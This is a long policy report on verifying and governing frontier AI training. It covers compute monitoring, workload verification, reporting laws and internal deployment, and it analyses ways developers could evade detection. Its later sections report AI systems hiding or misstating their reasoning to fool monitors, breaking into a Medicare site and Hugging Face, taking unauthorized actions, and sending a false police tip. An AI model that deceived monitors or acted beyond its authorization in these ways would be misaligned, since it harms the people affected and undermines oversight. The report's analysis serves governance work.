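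The two researchers then spent five rounds disguising training runs and improving the detector. They tried 20 families of disguise, each time testing the detector on a family it had never seen. Its accuracy averaged 92.2%, but was only 43 to 87% in the hardest cases. It did best on jobs that used several chips together, where it caught at least 99.6% of training runs. That is encouraging, since dangerous training would presumably use many chips, but the largest test used only eight.

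False alarms would be a nuisance for large providers. In tests where no one disguised the work, the detector wrongly flagged about 3% of jobs that weren't training. If a provider had 10,000 jobs and ten of them were secret training runs, the detector would probably flag all ten, along with about 300 innocent jobs. The provider could shorten the list by investigating only jobs that ran on thousands of chips for weeks.

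The method also assumes that nobody has falsified the readings. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a tenant, because the company controls the machines. But SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 and would control the readings there. Rahman and Tajdari say that a developer in that position would need chips with built-in protection against false readings.

Cloud companies may also have little reason to check what their customers are doing. CNAS pointed out in June 2026 that American providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they know with the government. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing providers to open encrypted customer data could conflict with the US Constitution's protections for privacy and free speech.

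### Training runs split into smaller jobs

A developer could divide one large run into smaller jobs to stay below a reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the way money launderers split up bank deposits. The jobs might run one after another or at the same time, possibly in different accounts or with different cloud companies.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers splitting a training run fairly easy to detect within a single company, which can see all of its own data centers and customer records. If the run is split across several companies, each sees only its own part. They could look for regular traffic between the parts, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects this to be difficult unless the companies share information. Newer training methods need so little communication that the sites training the model INTELLECT-1 exchanged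 updates only once every 38 minutes.

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies check who their customers are and report every large job to a central body, using anonymous identifiers. That body could then add up each customer's jobs. Most of the necessary data already exists, and they conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. They think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, Europe and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

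The plan in *Governing Through the Cloud* relies on fewer than ten cloud companies being able to host a leading training run. The paper estimates that a suitable threshold would force anyone evading it to split a run across more than ten companies. If both figures are right, there wouldn't be enough companies for that. The plan also relies on effective identity checks, but chip smugglers have repeatedly used shell companies to get past such checks.

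Seferis and Fist expect to slow secret training, not to make it impossible. They assume that a developer wants a new model within about 18 months, and they call a method "effectively safe" if it forces a developer who cheats to take three years or more, because the leading models will be more advanced by then. That standard is sensible if a model is dangerous only when it is ahead of others, but it merely delays a model that would be dangerous regardless of what others have.

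Some people reject the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes the strongest sceptical position to Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This is a good objection to a rule that covers every computer, but a much weaker one to a rule for jobs that occupy thousands of AI chips for months.

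### Six layers of checking

A government that distrusts its rival won't believe what the rival's cloud companies say. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, describe six largely independent ways to check, which they call layers. Three involve hardware and three involve people. All six are for work that uses thousands of AI chips over several months.

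| Layer | What exists | What is still research |
|---|---|---|
| Functions built into chips | Secure startup and encrypted processing on some chips | Proving what code ran, on chips that both sides trust |
| Network taps | The basic idea, which could work with existing chips | Suitable devices, and a way to show that the traffic matches only the declared work |
| Power and other sensors | Ordinary sensors, tested on a small scale | Predicting what honest work should look like, and tamper-proof cases |
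| Whistleblower programs | Precedents in other fields | How well they work against a state |
| Interviews with staff | Precedents in other fields | Reliable ways to detect lies |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hacking and intercepted communications | How much they would find |

Baker and colleagues think any one of these layers could be enough to verify compliance if governments built it fully. But they expect a cheat could get around the hardware layers until research has made substantial progress. Inspectors also have to establish that the declared work is what the operator says it is, that it follows the rules, that known data centers do no other work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A cheat will look for whichever of these the inspectors check least well.

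Verification methods that rely on people need the least preparation, so a new agreement would probably begin with them. Inspectors can count racks and compare serial numbers, but they learn almost nothing about a computation by looking at the hardware. The staff know far more, so inspectors could question engineers separately and look for contradictions, and governments could reward people who report violations.

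Interviewing staff works better when more people have to know about the project. A secret training run that fills a whole data center would involve a large staff, but a smaller job mixed in with thousands of legitimate ones might involve only a few loyal engineers. If AI agents did most of the research, as the argument about secret intelligence explosions assumes, there would be even fewer people to interview.

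### Measuring power

Inspectors who attach their own sensors don't have to trust the operator's readings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to measure the current that a chip drew over 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A program learned the current patterns of the permitted work (idling and inference) and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson alternated training with declared inference, the program detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

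It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A monitor for a whole data center would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run would cause.

The recording of permitted work is the weak point. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the monitor may later miss training without any sign that something is wrong. Leaving out permitted work is easier to notice, because the monitor then goes off constantly. The inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely, and probably repeat it whenever the company changed its software. The monitor would presumably also accept the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, since these are inference.

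Baker and colleagues propose using sensors to check what a data center's operator declares. The operator would declare every job, and the sensors would estimate how much computing the chips had done in total. If the declared jobs accounted for less than that total, inspectors would know that some computing had not been declared.

The sums would have to match very closely, because one percent of Colossus 2's capacity over a hundred days is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. An operator could also blame a shortfall on inefficiency, which is hard to disprove when real training runs have achieved anywhere from 18 to 56% of peak speed. Baker and colleagues therefore list predicting how efficiently a job should run as an unsolved research problem.

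### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator could report a training run as customer service. To catch this, inspectors could rerun a random sample of the logged jobs. If the operator says a model produced a certain answer, the same model should produce that answer again when given the same input.

Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat much of the work. If they re-ran one in every million logged answers, and the operator had logged three million false ones, there would be a 95% chance of the sample including at least one of them. But sampling can't reveal work that the operator never logged, so inspectors also need network taps, which copy the data passing between machines, or sensors.

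The re-runs must also happen on a computer that both sides trust. If the inspectors control it, they might steal the company's model or its customers' data, but if the company controls it, the company might fake the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the calculation and cross-checking the results, so that neither side would have to trust any of the other's digital equipment. The checking computer would release only a report in a format that both sides had agreed on beforehand.

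Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* puts the normal mismatch in current prototypes at 1% and raises the concern that an operator could hide a forbidden model's work in that 1%. A commenter replied that the mismatches are scattered, affecting about one token in every hundred of an honest answer. An answer from a different model would have many more, so inspectors could spot it by comparing whole answers. That seems right, although an operator might still hide a little information in the scattered errors.

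Inspectors could also try to make training impractical instead of detecting it. Plan A suggests removing the fast network between racks and limiting the speed of the slower network that remains. A chatbot's text takes up very little space, but a full update to a trillion-parameter model is about a terabyte, even at one byte per parameter. Sending that update over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would take 28 hours, while ordinary training sends one every few seconds or minutes. Methods such as DiLoCo need far less communication and would recover some of the lost speed, but nobody has published a test of them with thousands of racks under such a limit.

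### Mathematical proof and functions inside chips

Inspectors wouldn't need to re-run a model to check where an answer came from if the company could prove it. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. A company using it publishes a fingerprint of a model's weights, and each answer can come with a proof that those weights produced it. The proof doesn't reveal the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that these proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

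Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports a test on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. One H100 took roughly nine seconds to produce proofs for 1,000 tokens. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for the same amount of text. An ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds.

Making a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing the answer, so proving every answer would be impractical. But if inspectors asked for proofs of one answer in 10,000, chosen at random afterward, the proofs would add less than 1% to the chip time used.

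A regulator could use FlashProve to check that a company was serving customers with an approved model. But the proof covers only the answer, so it doesn't rule out that the chips also did other work, or that the company is using the approved model's answers to train a more powerful one.

The most intrusive layer is inside the chip. Some chips can already check their own software at startup and encrypt data while they work on it, mainly to protect customers from hackers. Chips could also keep a protected log of the programs they run, much like the fingerprints in Shavit's 2023 proposal. Baker and colleagues say this would give inspectors the clearest view, but it would require them to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. China would have to trust Nvidia's chips, and the United States Huawei's. Governments might also have to replace many existing chips whose security is too weak. Seferis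 and Fist cite an estimate that building the necessary technology into chips and servers would take two to four years.

None of these hardware tools is ready for a treaty. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, governments that agreed to pause training today would probably have to shut data centers down and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let them turn the data centers back on for permitted work. If that is right, the third claim already holds for a data center that is supposed to be off, but not yet for one that is running in a rival's territory.

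### Having companies account for their compute

A company that cooperates can provide much better information than any sensor. Dean and Larsen (2026), who both work with the AI Futures Project, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute and have an outside auditor check what they publish.

Each company would log every job, recording who ran it, which chips, model and data it used, and whether the results would feed into training. AI systems and human reviewers would then decide whether the job helped make AI more capable. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with an error estimate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as harmless.

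The table shows the proposal's example of what a company would disclose before and after deliberately slowing down. The numbers don't describe a real company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer answers later used to improve models | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research to make AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
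| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This design avoids having to tell training from inference. Dean and Larsen class the attempts in reinforcement learning as internal inference, and count them as capabilities research if their purpose is to make a better model. The same applies to an agent's work on the next model. But someone has to judge each job's purpose, and many jobs have more than one. A safety experiment, for example, can easily produce a more useful model. Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that they can't give a precise definition.

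Dean and Larsen also say the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then be under a lot of pressure to cheat. Two of their main worries are that a company would do research on computers outside the log or label capabilities research as something else. Executives might lie, or employees might deceive them. They propose making false reports legally risky, for instance by including the reports in financial disclosures, so that a company's leaders would have their own reasons to check them.

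With stronger auditing, they estimate that the error could be kept to about 6% even if companies were trying hard to cheat. Nobody has tested this at a real company. Dean and Larsen want companies to cap capabilities research at 15% of their compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If the 6% means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% might actually be using 21%, which is still far less than the 64% in the example.

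The same error would be far too large for enforcing a ban on particular training runs. Six percent of Colossus 2 could complete a run of 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, which is more than 200 times the limit in the MIRI treaty. Disclosures of this kind could show whether a company had slowed its research overall, but they couldn't rule out that it had trained a forbidden model.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research short of switching the chips off needs something like these disclosures. Even a rule that isn't about compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally, fails if the company can break it on chips that nobody is monitoring. The argument is persuasive, and it means that an auditor has to know about all of the company's chips, including any at undeclared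 sites.

### What perfect records would leave out

Suppose auditors had a complete and honest record of every job in a data center. They would know that a company had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which data it had used, and how much compute had since gone into serving customers. They still wouldn't know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would follow its developer's instructions. Hooker's comparisons suggest that two models with the same training compute can have very different abilities.

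A record of large jobs also reveals little about small ones. A model may need only a few chips and a few seconds to answer a dangerous question. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even if used only on a small scale. Network taps and functions inside chips might be able to track such use, but its power draw would fall within a power sensor's margin of error.

To learn what a model can do, somebody has to test the model itself. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate unsolved problem, because existing tests of both risks and safeguards are limited. They add that even perfect tests would not help if inspectors couldn't run them without exposing the company's secrets, or didn't know the model existed.

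## What developers must report, and what stays inside the company

Inspectors can't test a model they don't know exists. The simplest way for a government to learn about a model is to require its developer to report it, and several governments now do. But most of the reporting duties in force in December 2026 begin when a company releases a model or after something has gone wrong. Only the European Union's rule can require notice before training starts. No American rule in force requires a company to announce a training run.

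### Why the laws count operations

Most of these laws use compute thresholds, despite Hooker's objections. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins, and a regulator can check the figure afterward. This matters a lot for early warning, because nobody can test what a model does until it exists. A threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford runs that large.

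In 2023 some of the companies that a threshold would cover supported the idea. OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft thought compute might be the best option available.

California tried to go further in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train. The governor vetoed it, and the state passed a weaker law, SB 53, the following year.

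### The rules at the end of 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Who learns what | When | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, or owning a very large cluster | Commerce Department: training plans, security, test results | Before and during training | $10,000 fine and a year in prison | Revoked January 2025 |
| US cloud rule | Foreign customer renting chips to train a large model | Commerce Department: the customer and the training run | Within 15 days | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison | Proposed January 2024, never completed |
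| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission: that the model passes the threshold, then risk reports | Within two weeks of knowing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Public: safety policies and release reports. State emergency office: incidents and risks from internal use | At release, every three months, and 15 days after an incident | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
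| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Public: safety policies. State financial regulator: incidents | 72 hours after an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| China's filing rules | A generative AI service that could sway public opinion | Internet regulator: training data, safety tests, the algorithm | Before public launch | Fines and suspension of the service | In force since August 2023 |
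| US testing framework | Classified measure of hacking ability | Federal government: access to the model | Up to 30 days before outside partners get it | None | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Signing it | The company's own safety team, auditor and board | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | None | Voluntary |

The revoked order would have given the earliest warning. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) covered planned training as well as training already under way. It also required owners of large clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power, whatever the chips were doing. The reporting threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their usual peak speed. A cluster that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

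In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring AI developers to report quarterly, including on any reportable activity planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

The companion rule would have required cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and to tell the department when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It would not have covered American customers. The department never completed the rule, so these checks remain voluntary.

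Europe's threshold is ten times lower. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. Under guidelines from July 2025, developers should estimate their total compute before the main training run begins, so in principle the notice can arrive before that run starts. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 were mainly meant to delay rules for sensitive uses such as hiring, and would not change this duty.

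China's filing rules have no compute threshold. Officials mainly want to know whether a chatbot will produce forbidden content, and the official standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A company does not have to file if it offers no service to the public in mainland China.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's SB 53. The rewrite also moved the start date to January 2027. The amended act differs from SB 53 mainly in its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

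The federal government may yet override both state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily block certain state AI laws. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI challenging a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and neither Congress nor a court appears to have displaced either law by early December.

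### Washington's voluntary arrangements

In June 2026, the Trump administration's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a process in which the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on how good they are at hacking. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", who use it to strengthen important computer systems. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

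An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had asked for 14. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the signed order but complained in Newsday that the administration was redoing something it had hastily dismantled.

The framework gives later warning than a count of operations would, because there has to be a model to test. It also covers only hacking, so a model unusually good at virology or AI research could fall outside it.

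Outsiders can't judge how well the framework works because the government hasn't published it. The government met its August 1 deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

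The day before, 28 organizations had asked the president to release the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some details may have to stay secret, but argues that knowing the framework when others don't could help the largest companies shape the rules in their favor. It adds that Congress needs to see the framework to write a law.

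The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the one-page promise, which calls for four layers of controls and auditing. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formal self-regulation.

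The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads that group, as Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
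- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Hiring an auditor is progress if the auditor can see unreleased models. But the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits, and none of these commitments includes telling the government about a training run. Microsoft and Amazon, which run many of the data centers that AI developers rent, haven't signed.

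### A 10²⁶ run, date by date

Suppose an American company with $5 billion in annual revenue plans a training run of slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP, using about 29,000 H100s for a hundred days. The company does business in California and New York and intends to sell the model in Europe. The dates below are invented, but the deadlines come from the rules above.

| Date | Event | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|
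| December 14, 2026 | The company approves the run | European Commission, by December 28 |
| January 11, 2027 | Training begins | Nobody |
| January 21 | The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Nobody new |
| April 21 | Training ends, just above 10²⁶ FLOP | Nobody |
| April 28 | Staff start using the model for AI research | California, in a confidential summary by about the end of July |
| May 10 | The model deceives its monitors | New York by May 13 and California by May 25, if the event meets the legal definition |
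| July 3 | The government may start testing | Federal government, if the company volunteers |
| August 2 | Trusted partners get access | The public, through California's release report, unless the partners are only testing the model |
| September 1 | The model goes on sale | Everyone |

Under the rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, this run could have appeared in a report due on October 15, 2026, almost three months before the chips started running. Currently, the federal government might not learn of it until July, and will learn of it then only if the company chooses to take part.

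The Commission gets notice early, but it learns little more than that a model will pass the threshold. Officials would have to ask further questions to learn what the company was training the model to do. They would also have to rely on the company's honesty, unless someone linked the notice to a particular data center.

A Chinese company with the same schedule would file with the internet regulator before launching a public chatbot, probably in the summer. If it kept the model for its own researchers, the filing rules wouldn't apply.

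If the company never releases the model, the last three rows of the table do not apply. The European notice may not be required either, because the AI Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses but also says that the rules should always apply to models with "systemic risk", so it is hard to predict how a court would treat a model used only for research.

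### Models that companies keep for themselves

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model it hasn't released. Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, examined it in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Apollo was most concerned about companies using their best models to automate AI research, which it said could go badly in two ways. A model with its own goals could influence its successors or acquire resources before anyone noticed. A small group inside a company could also use a system much better than anyone else's to gain power that no outside body could check.

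Apollo pointed out that governments regulate other industries before a product goes on sale. For example, they regulate work with dangerous pathogens inside the laboratory. Apollo recommended that AI companies apply their safety policies to internal models, decide who may use those models and for what, and share some information with government agencies.

The scenario looks less speculative now than it did in 2025. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than any on sale, and that internal tests had shown these models were difficult or impossible to control. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy monitors. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for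 internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

These accounts are anonymous, and outsiders can't check them. But there is already public evidence of what unreleased models can do. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that unreleased models were behind a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. In both cases, the company had already been using the model when the public learned about its abilities from something it had done.

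Most reporting duties start at release, so a company that decides a model is too dangerous to release avoids most of them. Keeping such a model from the public is often sensible, because it prevents customers from misusing it and makes it harder for rivals to copy the model from its answers. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

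### What outsiders learn late

Public benchmarks can show that a released model is good at programming, but not how much it speeds up its own developer's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same point and concludes that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

Anthropic has published some of that evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The figures came out in June, about seven months after the first result and two months after the second.

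Two months is most of the time the imaginary company needed for its training run. Other companies could publish less, publish later or not publish at all, and readers can't easily compare figures that each company defines for itself. Anthropic also chose which experiments to describe.

Some facts become public by accident. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a committee that can hold back the company's models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the public learned the committee had delayed releases from its chair Zico Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Without that lawsuit, outsiders might still not know whether the committee had ever used this power.

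### What California hears about internal use

SB 53 is the first American law to deal directly with how companies use their own AI models internally. It requires large developers to publish a safety policy explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

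This gives officials a reason to ask about models that nobody outside the company has seen. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the company decides how to carry out the assessment. The law doesn't set a standard for how much AI research a model may do, or require the company to say how much it is doing.

The revenue test leaves out some companies that ought to worry regulators. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. Such a company could raise billions of dollars and train an enormous model while earning far less than $500 million a year. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to submit summaries on internal use.

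The fines are also small for companies this size. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Anthropic spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The European penalty is more serious. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion.

Incident reports cover internal models too, but the definition is narrow. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it happens outside a test and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The developer makes that judgment first, and a company that sees the episode as a harmless malfunction may not report it. (How quickly companies have reported real incidents belongs to the next section.)

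### Employees as a source

If a company leaves something out of its reports, its employees may be the only people who know. Reporters learned about the models at Anthropic and OpenAI from employees. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Employees who speak out about an AI company can lose money. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy after the story came out. Staff at AI companies often have much of their wealth in company shares, so even a lawful complaint can cost them a lot if it lowers the share price.

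SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a serious danger to public safety or a violation of the law. But the main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who came across a secret research program while repairing servers might not be covered. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

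The law protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. It doesn't list journalists, so the people who spoke to Mills would have had little protection under it, although the public learned more about unreleased models from them than it had from any official report.

Since August 2026, European law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect people who report security flaws, legal violations and dangers to public safety. Even a good law can do little if AI agents do most of the research and hardly anyone knows enough about it to report a problem.

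### The companies' reasons for secrecy

A company that reports candidly may help its rivals, attract spies or give the government reasons to restrict it. BGR reports that people in the industry worry the voluntary system will later become mandatory. Criminals could also learn from an incident report how a model got around its safeguards.

The risks from rivals, spies and criminals are good reasons to keep some reports confidential, but not to hide a training run's existence from a government. A rival would learn very little from the number of operations and the starting date. The June order already provides for confidentiality, limits on use and protection of intellectual property when a company shares a model with the government.

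In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, say companies could safely publish much more. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, data and training in detail in 2020, and Google published research in 2022 on how a model's performance depends on compute and data. Fist and Khan's group expect that the leading American and Chinese companies already know most general facts of this kind. They want companies to disclose how well AI can do particular research tasks, how much of their own research they have automated, and how they manage the risks.

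But Fist and colleagues would have the law require public disclosure only on risk management and related matters, and they accept that companies may need to keep some recent breakthroughs from the public. That exception is reasonable for national security, but it could cover the breakthroughs that outsiders most need to know about. Telling a few officials in confidence would reduce the problem. The group also suggests placing staff from CAISI, the government's AI testing center, inside the companies, where they could see major research projects and internal models.

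Two bills in Congress would make some reporting mandatory. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. It is close to a national version of SB 53.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a company to report an internal model that, "when unprompted", had shown it could materially speed up or automate AI research. This would cover the danger that worried Apollo, even if the company never planned to sell the model and had trained it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But "materially" is much harder to measure than a number of operations, and the company would be the first to decide what it meant. The wording could also leave out the most common case, since researchers who use a model to speed up their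 work normally prompt it to do so.

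## Whether anyone could stop a project in time

Most of the reports described above arrive after a model exists. Whether anyone could still stop the project by then depends on how long each stage takes and when the danger becomes clear.

| Stage | How long it takes | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Building a site | From just under 8 months (Colossus 2) to 20 (Horinger) before the first chips run | That someone will soon have a lot of compute |
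| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 days on 29,000 H100s, or two and a half days on all of Colossus 2 | Very little without access to the site or its records |
| Testing and internal use | As long as the company likes | What the model can do, if the company tells them |
| A big job for a team of finished agents | 88 hours in one famous case | Perhaps only the result |

In the best-known case, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an old question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof harmed nobody, but that many agents could also spend 88 hours attacking computer networks. A government that learned of such an attack on the second day would have about two days to investigate, decide and act.

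A government usually has about a year to act while a site is being built. But at that stage it knows only how big the site will be, so it would be closing a business worth billions of dollars on a guess. The case for stopping is much stronger once tests show that a model can break into secure networks, but by then the model is already on the company's computers, where someone could copy or steal it.

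Danger can also become apparent partway through development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Within three days it had announced a pause in some of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model's development because of its hacking ability. This is about the best case one could hope for, because OpenAI looked for the danger, found it before release and told the public.

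### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent with instructions to research medical spending tried to get private data from a national health institute and failed. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament:

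- By August 12, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach. It came to light in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs."
- On September 10, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- The agency's staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15.
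- The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived, three months after the breach.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish investigating before it wrote to the agencies, but it now says it should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles says Altman didn't mention the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech to the United Nations. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

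Other incidents that year followed a similar pattern:

| Incident | Time until the company noticed | Time until outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models took unauthorized actions during security tests, from April | About three months | About three months |
| OpenAI agent entered the Medicare website, June | Up to 54 days | 83 days |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, July | About a week | A few weeks at most |
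| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police, July | Up to two months | About two months |

The police had marked the false tip as spam. They called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most closely watched companies in the world, and they weren't hiding these projects. The evidence was in the transcripts of what the agents had done, so satellite images, chip registers and power records wouldn't have helped. Only the companies and their testing partners held the transcripts, and for weeks nobody read the relevant ones. OpenAI had a monitoring tool that could have caught the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, for a Chinese financial news site, 杨 reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company hadn't used the tool on that test because it had underestimated the model.

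When Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on July 23, it found possible cases of unauthorized internet access and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. But its first reply to the office of Representative Casar, a member of Congress, didn't answer whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had noticed strange network traffic before July 23, so the office asked again in a follow-up letter.

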